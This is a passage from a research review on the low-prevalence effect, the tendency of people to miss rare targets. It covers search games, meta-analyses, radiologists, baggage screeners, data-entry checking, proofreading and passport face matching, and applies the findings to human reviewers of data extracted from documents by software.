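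According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the game had 78 forbidden items, of which 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found these 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In a logarithmic relationship, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by the same number of percentage points, so a drop from 1 to 0.1 percent reduces detection as much as a drop from 10 to 1 percent.

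The data were not collected for an experiment, so the rare and common items were different objects, and some of the gap could come from how visible or familiar each one was. Players also had less practice at recognising the rare items. That may not matter much for a firm, since its reviewers would have just as little practice with unusual errors.

More importantly, each item's own frequency affected how reliably players found it. All the players were searching for forbidden items in general, and they reliably found the common ones. Mitroff said searchers seemed to be "highly sensitive to the individual frequency rates of the targets" and gave low priority to those that appeared very rarely.

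In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, people searched for Ts and Ls at the same time. One letter appeared in 10 percent of displays and the other in 40 percent, and people missed the rarer letter more often. Quitting early cannot explain the difference, because a person who stops searching does not know which letter is still there and should miss both equally. People must have been more ready to notice or accept the letter they saw more often.

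People are even more likely to miss a rare target when it is also loosely defined. Wolfe and colleagues (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, had people search for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain categories. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9 percent of the specific targets and 23 percent of the categorical ones. When only a fifth of the targets were categorical, people missed 5 percent of the specific targets and 37.5 percent of the categorical ones. The gap closed only when categorical targets were four times as common as specific ones. The researchers designed the experiment to model incidental findings in radiology, such as a tumour on a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason.

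Extraction errors have a similar structure. A misread digit is a specific thing to look for, and a reviewer who corrects several a day will stay alert to it. Figures that are printed on the page but mean something else are a looser category. Suppose software gets 10 percent of fields wrong, far more than the systems at issue do, but only one error in a hundred is of this second kind. The reviewer would see errors all day, yet this kind would appear in only 0.1 percent of fields, as seldom as the rarest items in Airport Scanner. It would be equally rare if software got 1 percent of fields wrong and a tenth of those errors were of this kind.

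If each 30-field document counts as one search and errors are independent, such an error would appear in about 3 percent of searches, and players found most items that were at least that common. The game results therefore don't provide a single forecast for document review, but they suggest that reviewers could miss unusual errors much more often than the average miss rate indicates.

### The pooled results

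Caruso and colleagues have combined the largest set of these experiments. They screened nearly 2,000 articles and found 62 usable comparisons of low and medium prevalence in 29 publications. They put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

The average effect on the decision criterion was −1.80, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. It is negative because the criterion was lower at medium prevalence, which means people were less willing to report a target when targets were rare. The effect is more than twice the size of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large. The average effect on sensitivity was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which is compatible with no change.

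We cannot convert g directly into a miss rate, because g depends on how much people differ from one another, and the miss rate also depends on how hard the task is. Caruso and colleagues estimated that a new study of this type could find a criterion effect anywhere between −3.50 and −0.10. The direction is predictable, but the effect may be very large in one task and barely visible in another.

Some studies have found no rise in misses. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, tested people with and without medical training on a task modelled on an earlier experiment that had shown the effect. Low prevalence did not increase misses, even among novices. The researchers suggest the task may have been too easy, since people made few errors overall. This fits signal detection theory, which predicts that a shift in criterion causes fewer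 extra misses when targets stand out clearly. However, the effect did appear in the studies of horizontal lines among vertical ones, so an easy task does not always prevent it.

The effect seems real, but the average of −1.80 could well be an overestimate. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results and researchers don't submit weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between tasks are the more likely cause, and they point out that some missing null results would hardly cancel an effect this large. However, they could analyze fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria, because the publications did not report enough data.

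The type of picture, the searcher's expertise and the time limit made no reliable difference to the criterion shift. The effect does not seem limited to one type of picture, which is mildly encouraging for applying the results to documents. But the pictures showed letters, shapes, objects, luggage or medical scans, and people did not compare a typed value with its source in any of these categories.

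### Between 10 percent and 0.1 percent

The criterion effect grew by 0.054 for each additional percentage point of difference between the two prevalence levels, and the relationship looked roughly linear. By that estimate, the effect should be about half a unit larger when prevalence falls from 50 to 1 percent than when it falls from 50 to 10 percent. A further fall from 1 to 0.1 percent should add only 0.05.

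Mitroff and Biggs's logarithmic curve implies the opposite, that detection collapses when prevalence is below 1 percent. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the straight line describes the criterion for a whole search and the curve describes the detection of particular items. But if a firm improved its software from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy, the straight line predicts almost no change in the reviewers' criterion, while the curve predicts that they would miss a much larger share of the remaining errors.

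The pooled experiments don't show which of the two curves is right, because few of their low-prevalence conditions were above 10 or below 1 percent. More data support the logarithmic curve at the lowest prevalences, although those data come from a game. It also seems more natural that people would respond to ratios, since seeing one error a week is a very different experience for a reviewer from seeing two a day, even if both error rates round to zero.

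### When nobody says who was right

In many of these experiments, people learned after every answer whether they were correct. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments with this feedback than in those without it. The difference was 0.97, about half the average effect, but the confidence interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was right, so people learn to expect no target.

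Without feedback, rarity can have the reverse effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed in 2018 that people may widen a category when examples of it become scarce, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. In their best-known experiment, people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. A person who rarely finds a target and gets no feedback may suspect that they are missing some and start to accept weaker examples. Lyu and colleagues later reported that the category widened without feedback but narrowed with it.

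Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested the role of feedback in a visual search for a T among Ls. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when 20 percent of displays contained a target than when 80 percent did. The 98 people without feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare. In a large online study of skin lesions, Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, also found the low-prevalence effect only with feedback. Without feedback, the criterion moved slightly in the other direction, but this could have been due to chance. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for road hazards and cancerous blood cells, where withholding feedback removed the effect but did not reverse it.

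Document reviewers seldom learn at once whether they were right, so laboratory figures obtained with constant feedback may overstate how many errors reviewers miss. A periodic quality report would be closer to block feedback, a summary given after a batch of trials. Caruso and colleagues found that block feedback had no reliable influence on the criterion, but they had only six estimates, all from one publication.

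Concept change would also look different in a bank, because it needs borderline cases and payslips contain few of them. An extracted net pay figure, for example, either matches the payslip or doesn't. A reviewer worried about missing errors might instead start challenging "St." where the document has "Street", or sending back scans that are faint but legible. The bank would notice a slower queue and more needless corrections.

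But the low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and the miss rate still rose from 10 to 31 percent. Becker and colleagues also found the effect without feedback in their first experiment. When Van Wert and colleagues gave no feedback after each answer, the effect still occurred, though it was weaker than in a very similar 2007 experiment with feedback.

People's expectations may explain part of the disagreement. Before each set of 200 pictures, Fleck and Mitroff's program told people whether targets would be common or rare, so they did not need feedback to find out. Consistent with this explanation, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff reported in 2021 that minor differences in the initial instructions had a major effect on searches without feedback.

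Reviewers often have this kind of information too. A manager who announces that the new software gets 99 percent of fields right is telling them to expect few errors, and months of finding few will seem to confirm it. Such reviewers may be closer to Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers than to Cox's, even if nobody tells them whether their answers are right. A firm could test this cheaply by giving two groups of reviewers the same documents and telling only one group how accurate the software is.

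## Studies of radiologists and airport screeners

Studies of radiologists and airport screeners can test whether skill or responsibility protects people from the low-prevalence effect. These professionals are trained, and their misses can lead to deaths, whereas most of the volunteers in the experiments described so far had little training and faced no serious consequences if they missed a target. Caruso and colleagues' pooled results give a first reason to doubt that skill or responsibility helps, since expertise made no reliable difference.

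Researchers can learn little about the effect from ordinary hospital records. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that a patient whose cancer a radiologist missed may never return to the clinic, in which case nobody learns of the mistake. Researchers can re-examine the earlier scans of patients who were later found to have cancer, and *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review, reports that nearly half of all missed breast cancers are visible on such scans. But a tumour is easier to see for someone who knows that one developed. The records also include no period when cancer was common that researchers could use for comparison.

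### Known cancers in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 showing cancer and 50 normal, to the routine work of a hospital's breast screening service. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. The 14 radiologists, who had 5 to 30 years of experience, had agreed to take part, but the added cases carried invented names and were spread over nine months. No radiologist reported recognising one as out of place. Only one radiologist read each case.

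Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half the cases showed cancer.

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30 percent) in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20 percent of the normal cases in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All 15 cancers missed in the clinic were detectable, since all six laboratory readers found seven of them and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

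However, the two phases differed in more than prevalence. One took place at work and the other in a test, and eight of the radiologists took part only in the first. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. That seems right, but a clinic may also have more interruptions than a laboratory, and people may concentrate better when they know someone is scoring them. The pattern was the same among the six radiologists who took part in both phases, but with fewer cases to support it.

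The false alarm rates also suggest that a shift in criterion does not fully explain the higher miss rate in the clinic. Under signal detection theory, the pooled rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.8 and only the criterion had moved, the miss rate at the observed false alarm rate would have been about 17 percent, not 30. Perhaps the radiologists stopped searching sooner in the clinic or were more distracted there. The difference could also be due to chance, since 15 misses out of 50 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 19 to 44 percent.

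A better-controlled experiment would be very hard to run. Evans and colleagues note that radiologists would notice at once if even 10 percent of their screening patients had cancer. Running the low-prevalence phase in a laboratory would require busy specialists to read thousands of normal mammograms without helping any patient.

Wolfe later suggested that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of the errors in breast screening, because the 30 percent miss rate is close to what other researchers have estimated for screening in general. This guess assumes that prevalence caused most of the difference between the clinic and the laboratory. It also generalises from fairly subtle cancers, since a radiologist had passed some of the inserted images as normal a year or two before the cancer was found.

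### Cervical smears and simulated luggage

In 2011, Evans and other colleagues had already tested cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease, on photographs of cells from cervical screening. Half the photographs showed an abnormality in one condition, and only 2 or 5 percent did in the other. A group in Boston missed 17 percent of the abnormalities when they were common and 30 percent when they were rare. A group in South Wales missed 27 percent and 42 percent. The two groups saw different photographs, so the difference between their miss rates means little.

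The cytologists did the same kind of task in both conditions, so this study is better evidence about rarity than the mammography study, but no patient's health depended on their answers. The two studies have opposite weaknesses, so their agreement adds some support to the finding. A complete smear can hold many thousands of cells and takes much longer to search than a photograph of some cells, so cytologists at work have far more opportunity to stop too soon.

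Wolfe and three colleagues reported a similar effect in US airport screening officers in 2013. The 125 officers had just finished training and searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation, so they had good reason to try hard. At most 5 percent of the bags contained a threat in the first three blocks, and half did in the fourth. The officers detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth block, but practice or feedback could explain some of the improvement, because they had already completed three blocks and only in the fourth did they learn whether their answers were right. The officers were also new to the job, so the experiment did not test whether years at a checkpoint would have helped.

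### What failed airport tests show

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) introduces the low-prevalence effect by noting that baggage screeners have miss rates as high as 95 percent. The figure comes from a 2015 ABC News story about undercover tests at US airports. According to Slashdot's account of the story, *US Airport Screeners Missed 95% of Weapons, Explosives In Undercover Tests*, 95 percent of the agents who tested checkpoints got weapons through. In one test an alarm sounded, but the officer who patted the agent down missed a fake explosive taped to the agent's back.

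That failure did not involve searching an X-ray image. The tests measured the whole checkpoint, including the scanners, the pat-downs and the testers' skill at hiding things. Nobody repeated them with half the passengers carrying weapons. The results are a reason to worry about airport security, but they don't show how much the rarity of weapons contributed.

Many airports also routinely collect data by projecting images of fake threats into X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screener reacts. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that airports use these records to measure performance. The records have gaps, and *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, charts the share of airports that did not report such data between 2009 and 2014. Each projected threat also makes threats slightly more common for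 the screener, which alters the condition a researcher would want to study.

### Radiologists who did not seem to be affected

Some studies of radiologists appear to contradict the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory study published in 2003, Gur and colleagues changed the prevalence of disease and found no change in radiologists' accuracy. They measured accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), as Evans and colleagues explain. To calculate the AUC, researchers ask radiologists to rate how suspicious each image looks. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

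The AUC does not depend on the decision criterion. A reviewer with a d' of 3 has an AUC of about 0.98 whether the miss rate is 7 percent or 51 percent. A radiologist could therefore rank the images just as well at low prevalence and still miss more cancers. Gur and colleagues later reanalysed the 2003 data and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. Evans and colleagues consider this consistent with a shift in criterion.

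The unchanged AUC suggests that Gur's readers kept looking. If they had often stopped before they reached the diseased area, they would have given low ratings to abnormal images, and the AUC would have fallen. The unchanged AUC therefore makes it a little more likely that the lower sensitivity in the mammography clinic came from the setting or from chance, and not from rarity itself.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is harder to reconcile with the other results because it measured misses directly. Ten radiologists and ten novices each judged 2,000 lung images, which stayed on the screen for at most a second. Half the images contained one of three lesions: a bulla (an air pocket that usually has no medical importance), a ground-glass nodule (sometimes an early cancer), or a cancer.

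| Lesion | Images containing it | Missed by novices | Missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | 40% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Ground-glass nodule | 8% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 11.5% | 1.5% |

The novices' average miss rates rose as the lesions became rarer. The differences were not statistically significant, but the test was weak, with only ten people and a standard error of more than five percentage points on the cancer figure. By contrast, the radiologists clearly missed a larger share of the common lesion than of the two rare ones.

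Nakashima and colleagues, who ran the experiment, offer two explanations besides the task being easy. First, participants had to press a different key for each kind of lesion, which may have kept them from answering "absent" out of habit. Second, the radiologists knew which lesions mattered. The second explanation fits the results well, because the radiologists did much better than the novices on the two serious lesions but no better on bullas, which radiologists often leave out of their reports.

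The radiologists in the mammography clinic knew that cancer is serious, but they still missed 30 percent of the inserted cases. Two differences from the lung study may explain this. The lung lesions were black, grey or white circles, visibly larger than the blood vessels around them, whereas many of the breast cancers were subtle. And because half the lung images were abnormal, the radiologists never faced the long runs of normal images usual in screening. Overall prevalence cannot be the only reason, since people in other experiments missed the rarer kind of target even when targets in general were common. It seems most likely that knowing the stakes helps when the target is easy to recognise and the reader is already finding targets, and helps less when nearly every search finds nothing.

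If this is right, a reviewer who regularly corrects harmless spelling differences in a mixed batch of documents might still catch a rare wrong account number, provided the reviewer knows that such errors are serious. That knowledge might help less when the software makes hardly any errors of any kind.

### From scans and suitcases to documents

Long training did not remove the effect in these professions, so there is little reason to think that a training course would remove it for office staff. However, much of that training teaches people to interpret images. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* explains that many objects look very different in an X-ray image, so screeners need initial and recurrent training to recognise them. International regulations require both. Office staff don't need a similar skill to check a typed date against a printed one.

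Document reviewers should therefore be better at telling errors from correct values than radiologists are at telling who has cancer. Even in the laboratory, with cancer in half the cases, the radiologists missed 12 percent of the cancers and flagged 27 percent of the healthy women. It would be unacceptable for a reviewer to challenge a quarter of all correct payslip values. So the radiologists' miss rates are a poor guide to how many errors reviewers will miss in clean documents, though they may be a better guide for faint scans and handwriting.

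A document reviewer can also settle most doubts alone, often in a few seconds by zooming in on a digit. A radiologist who suspects cancer has to recommend further tests, which are unnecessary if the patient is healthy. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that when an airport screener rejects a bag, it is usually searched by hand while other passengers wait and worry about their flights. Because false suspicions cause so little trouble in document review, a bank could reasonably ask its reviewers to look twice far more often than a hospital could ask its radiologists to recall patients.

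Document review is closer in pace to airport screening than to radiology. Donnelly and colleagues report that screeners often take only about six seconds per bag, while the radiologists in the laboratory averaged almost two minutes per case. A person who confirms a payslip field by field may spend even less than six seconds on each field. US screeners have typically worked at the X-ray machine for half an hour at a time, with about an hour away from it between sessions, a protection against fatigue that office staff may lack.

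Prevalence also differs. Cancer is present in 0.3 percent of screening cases, while software that gets 98 or 99 percent of fields right makes errors in 1 or 2 percent of them, which is several times as often. The cytologists were tested at a prevalence of 2 or 5 percent, which is closer to that error rate, and they still missed about 1.5 times the share of abnormalities that they missed at 50 percent.

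People also differ a great deal in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students on a difficult search for a T among L-like shapes, with a target in 10 or 50 percent of displays. Students who did well at 50 percent also tended to do well at 10 percent (the correlation was 0.67). Peltier and Becker also describe an earlier study of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. A firm could probably identify its most reliable reviewers with a test batch containing many errors. But if the low-prevalence effect applies to these reviewers, they would all do better on the test than in daily work.

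The largest difference is that radiologists and airport screeners search an image for something that may not be there, while a reviewer of extracted data is given a finished answer and has to decide whether the document supports it. The mammograms did come with marks from detection software, but such marks only show where to look more closely.

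## Experiments on checking text, records and identity photographs

Unlike a baggage screener, a person checking extracted data knows what to look for and roughly where it is. The reviewer may have to search a long document for the right line, but then only has to compare two values.

A reviewer can miss an error by never comparing the two values, or by looking at both and not noticing that they differ, which can easily happen with 3,412.50 and 3,421.50. Experiments on checking differ in how easily these mistakes can occur. Someone comparing two photographs side by side can hardly skip the comparison, but someone checking hundreds of typed entries can skip many of them.

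### Checking typed data

The psychologist Kimberly Barchard and colleagues at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, have tested several ways of checking data typed in from paper. In visual checking, a person compares the screen with the paper. In double entry, the person types everything a second time and the computer flags any differences. In reading aloud, one person reads the paper sheets aloud while another checks the screen, or a single person does both.

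In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) deliberately introduced errors into the data from 20 sheets and randomly assigned 412 undergraduates to find and correct them using one of four methods. Double entry was substantially more accurate than the other three. Reading the data aloud without a partner was faster than double entry but less accurate, and it did better than visual checking on one type of data.

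*Checking Again Vs. Checking out Loud* (Barchard, Stephens and Ochoa, 2017) had earlier reported a similar result for 322 students with no data-entry experience. Double entry left the fewest errors and was the most likely to produce perfect data. Reading aloud alone came second.

*Check It* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) gives some idea of the size of the difference, though from a much smaller sample. Thirty-eight students checked 680 entries, some of them deliberately wrong. Visual checking left an average of 12.42 errors, reading aloud with a partner left 1.14, and double entry left 0.47. The paper does not report how many errors were planted, so the miss rate is uncertain. The visual checkers would have missed about 37 percent of the errors if 5 percent of the entries had been wrong, and about 18 percent if 10 percent had been wrong.

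Only 12 students checked by eye in that sample, so a few careless ones could have raised the group's average a great deal. Johnson and colleagues had to abandon their planned statistical test because some groups varied so much more than others. The ratio between visual checking and double entry is also unstable, because the 19 students using double entry left only about nine errors in total. Visual checking left about 26 times as many per person, but five more double-entry errors would have cut that ratio to 17. Reading aloud with a partner looked nearly perfect here, but only seven students tried it. In the 2019 experiment, it often did substantially worse than reading aloud without one.

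The largest difference appeared when people checked their own typing. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, had 195 undergraduates type in 30 data sheets. Visual checking produced about 31 times as many errors as double entry (2,958 percent more), and was not significantly better than typing the data once without checking. Two thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of questions captures the same thing. Some were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

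The errors in that experiment were the students' own, and they may well have been rarer than the planted errors in the other samples. A low-prevalence effect could therefore have made visual checking look worse. But people may also find it harder to see their own mistakes, or may be reluctant to recheck work they have just finished. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Double entry takes longer than visual checking, but in a study of 188 participants it still corrected more errors after Erosa, Anderson and colleagues (2012, *Visual Checking*) controlled for time. A statistical adjustment is weaker evidence than an experiment that makes everyone spend the same time, but it suggests that the benefit comes mainly from what people do during the check rather than from the extra time. Typing the values again makes a person read every field on the original sheet, and the computer then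 does the comparing. This makes it harder to skip a field or overlook a difference than it is in visual checking.

Other students working from the same sheets caught most of the errors that visual checkers missed, so those errors must have been legible. Poor eyesight or bad handwriting cannot explain most of the difference.

In the 2019 experiment, students who made mistakes with double entry had made the two sets of entries match each other instead of the original sheet, and some introduced new errors in the process. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a 2023 review, describes a similar method that some clinical researchers already use, in which two people type the data independently and a third settles the differences.

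Kawado and colleagues reported in 2003 that paid professionals detected 88.3 percent of errors in medical data with double entry but only 59.5 percent with reading aloud, which had looked nearly perfect with Johnson's seven students. One possible reason is that the professionals listened to speech software, while the students had a human partner who would stop and repeat an entry when they said "verify".

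Errors in real data can be very rare. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, compared methods on 398 questionnaires from Danish patients with hip replacements. Single entry, in which a person types each answer once, produced 8 errors in about 4,800 tick-box answers. Double entry and scanning software produced one each. Error rates were higher for the 99 handwritten numbers, where single entry produced two errors, double entry one and the software three, even though the software had referred a fifth of the numbers to a person. Paulsen and colleagues counted an answer as correct whenever all three methods agreed, so they would not have detected an error that all three made.

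These studies provide good evidence for double entry, though whether it would suit data extracted by software is a separate question. They provide almost no evidence on the low-prevalence effect, because each used a single set of errors and did not vary how common they were. The planted errors were probably also more common than errors in accurate document extraction, since Johnson's visual checkers left 1.8 percent of the entries wrong even after checking. The sessions were also short. Johnson's students needed 90 minutes, including training, and had been told to look for mistakes, which is very different from being a reviewer in the third month of a job who rarely finds any.

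### Varying the number of errors

The closest test of the question is Ahr's (1959) master's thesis at the University of New Mexico, *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*. Ahr tested whether proofreaders catch a larger share of errors when there are more of them. In the experiment, 216 students read a 15-page typed extract from a book about Canada and marked every typing error they found with an X. They worked at their own speed but could not reread the text.

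Ahr divided the students into six groups of 36. Over the first ten pages, each group's text contained 6, 9, 15, 30, 60 or 120 errors per five pages. A third of the errors were missing letters ("yor" for "your"), a third swapped letters ("tmie" for "time") and a third wrong letters ("wark" for "work"). Ahr used random numbers to choose where each error went.

The thesis does not give these densities as a share of words. A sample page has about 180 words, including the title, so five full pages probably held about 1,000. On that assumption, the share of words with errors ranged from 0.6 to 12 percent across the groups, which includes the 1 to 2 percent of interest here.

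| Errors per five pages | Approximate share of words | Missed, pages 1–5 | Missed, pages 6–10 | False alarms per student over ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 31% | 27% | 5.0 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 34% | 20% | 3.7 |
| 15 | 1.5% | 13% | 30% | 3.4 |
| 30 | 3% | 16% | 12% | 6.4 |
| 60 | 6% | 14% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 120 | 12% | 19% | 23% | 5.2 |

Averaged over the ten pages, students missed 29 percent of the errors at the lowest density and 14 percent at 30 errors per five pages. The miss rate was about the same at 60 errors and rose to 21 percent at 120. The differences between groups were statistically significant in both halves.

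Ahr explained the main trend much as later psychologists explained the low-prevalence effect, arguing that proofreaders who encounter few errors come to expect few and so become less ready to see one. Ahr suggested that the rise at the highest density occurred either because attention lapses briefly after each detection or because the students tired, as a text full of errors took longer to read. Ahr did not record reading times, so it is not possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

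The false alarms do not fit signal detection theory very well. If students had responded to rare errors by demanding more evidence, they should also have marked fewer correct words. But students at the lowest error density marked about as many correct words as those at the highest, and Ahr found no consistent trend in between. It seems more likely that students who saw few errors read less attentively.

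The results also have a serious weakness because all 36 students in a group read the same typescript. The result at the lowest density therefore depends on only 12 errors over ten pages. If one or two of those were hard to see, the whole group would have appeared careless. Ahr's statistical test treated the students as a random sample but did not account for differences between errors.

The appendix to the thesis suggests that this did happen. Wrong letters were the easiest kind of error to find overall, and students found 88 percent of them. But in the first five pages, students at the lowest density had only two wrong letters to find, and they missed them half the time. Without those two, they missed 22 percent of errors, compared with 19 percent for the same kinds of error in the group with 30 errors. Almost all of the difference between these two groups in the first five pages therefore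 came from the two wrong letters.

In the next five pages the lowest-density group missed more errors of every kind, so a hard pair of misprints does not fully explain the difference. The figures are unstable, though. Of the groups with 9 and 15 errors, one improved by 14 percentage points between the first five pages and the next, and the other got worse by 17, when the particular errors changed but each group's error density did not.

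For the last five pages, Ahr gave a third of each group a text with 6 errors, a third a text with 30 and a third a text with 120. If the students had learned to expect few errors, those who moved from a sparse text to a dense one might have kept missing many. Students who had earlier seen 30 or more errors per five pages found 79 percent of the errors in these last pages, and those who had seen fewer found 74 percent. The effect of earlier density was not statistically significant, and Ahr concluded that the experiment gave no evidence that a habit had carried over.

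The current density made no significant difference in the last five pages either. Students found 75 percent of the errors at the lowest density, 74 percent at the middle one and 80 percent at the highest, which weakens the case for Ahr's main result. Expectations formed at the old density may have weakened the effect of the new one, but the experiment had only 12 students for each combination of old and new density. Overall, the thesis modestly supports the idea that proofreaders miss more when errors are rare, though the doubling of the miss rate is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

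Proofreading also differs from document review because the reader has nothing to compare the text with. Anyone who knows English can see that "tmie" is wrong, but nobody can tell from the form alone that a net pay of 3,421.50 should be 3,412.50. Ahr describes an experiment that is closer to document review in this respect. In 1956, Weldon and two colleagues at the Sandia Corporation, an American weapons laboratory, had several groups of people check the settings on numbered dials for accuracy. The share of wrong settings ranged from 1.72 to 21.35 percent.

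At an error rate of 1.72 percent, the checkers missed about 19 percent of the wrong settings. At the three highest error rates, all above 13 percent, they missed between 3 and 5 percent. A separate test of skill with the dials indicated that differences in ability between the groups did not cause these results.

This is probably the best single indication of what might happen with extracted fields, because the checkers were judging numbers, they knew where to look, and one of the error rates was in the range of interest. If reviewers missed errors at the same rate, about three of 17 errors in 1,000 fields would remain. However, Ahr gives only detection rates, and without false alarm rates we cannot tell whether people shown few errors needed more evidence or paid less attention. Dials are also harder to read than typed figures on a clean scan.

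Another experiment from the same period measured how often people looked. The psychologist James Holland put people in a dark room with a dial that lit up for 0.07 seconds whenever they pressed a key, and asked them to report when the pointer moved. They could see the dial only by pressing the key, so Holland had a record of every look. Ahr recounts that people looked less often as the signals became rarer.

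Holland thought that finding a signal rewards a person for looking. On this view, a reviewer who repeatedly opens the scan and finds the value correct gets very little reward for looking, and so would skip comparisons rather than misjudge them. However, only two people took part in the comparison of signal rates, and watching a dial in the dark is much duller than most office work.

Nobody seems to have repeated Ahr's or Weldon's design with typed records and their source documents. A modern version would be inexpensive. It would need to give different reviewers different errors, or move the same errors between the sparse and dense batches, so that the result would not depend on a couple of hard cases.

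### Faces and identity documents

Researchers have studied rare mismatches much more thoroughly with faces. Like a reviewer of extracted data, a bank clerk or border officer comparing a person with a passport photograph knows exactly where to look and has to decide whether two things agree. That decision is hard when the face is unfamiliar. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, note that people often average only 70 to 80 percent correct with such faces.

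Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, compared how often people missed mismatches when they were common and when they were rare. According to Mueller and colleagues, people missed 25 percent of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched and nearly 50 percent when only a tenth were. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* reports a similar increase in errors, from 20 to 45 percent.

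The people in these experiments could take as long as they liked to decide. Papesh and other colleagues also tried warning them after mistakes and letting them reconsider their answers, but they still missed many rare mismatches. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers had corrected most of their misses when given the chance, because they had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key. People matching faces seem to have believed the two photographs showed the same person.

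A 2010 study did not find the effect. Participants judged 49 pairs of photographs that included either 24 mismatches or none, followed by one final mismatch. They were equally good at spotting the final mismatch at 2 percent and at 50 percent prevalence. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, question how that study chose its photographs. The two people in the final pair looked much more alike than those in the earlier mismatches. Participants who had seen 24 obvious mismatches may have learned to expect obvious ones, which would have hidden any benefit from seeing mismatches often.

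The 2010 study also gave no feedback after each answer, and Weatherford and colleagues tested whether this mattered. In their second experiment, 83 students each judged 100 pairs of photographs taken at least six months apart. Mismatches made up 10, 50 or 90 percent of the pairs. Some students got feedback after every answer, some only after mistakes, and some not at all. A third experiment with 85 students replaced one photograph in each pair with a selfie at least a year older.

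In both experiments, prevalence affected accuracy only when students got feedback. These students did better on whichever kind of pair was common and worse on the rare kind, presumably because feedback kept confirming that the common answer was right. Cox found a similar dependence on feedback when people searched for letters, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found it with simpler judgements in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*.

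Reviewers who get no feedback may still be subject to the low-prevalence effect. Each experiment had fewer than 30 students without feedback, divided among three levels of prevalence, so about nine people faced rare mismatches and each saw only ten of them. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in so small a group. In the selfie experiment, prevalence did shift the decision criterion of students without feedback, although their accuracy showed no reliable change.

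Feedback at work is also lopsided. Weatherford's team points out that a screener who rejects a genuine identity card soon learns of the mistake, because the owner produces another document, but a screener who accepts a false one may never find out. Bank reviewers get similarly lopsided feedback, which over time could teach them to approve more readily than they would if they got feedback on every decision.

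Experience does not seem to solve the problem. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found that officers who issue passports wrongly accepted 14 percent of fraudulent photographs when comparing them with the person in front of them. The officers did no better than students, and longer-serving officers did no better than newer ones, although some individuals were very accurate. In *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, Papesh tested more than 800 notaries, who check identities before witnessing documents such as mortgages. According to Mueller's team, the notaries performed about as well as untrained people.

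Those two studies concern overall accuracy, whereas *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) tested the effect of rarity, in three experiments on people with and without professional experience of checking identity cards. Both groups accepted a larger share of the false cards when false cards were rare. The first experiment included only 24 professionals, spread over three levels of prevalence and three kinds of feedback. It is reasonable evidence that rarity affects professionals too, but it was too small to detect a modest advantage for them over non-professionals.

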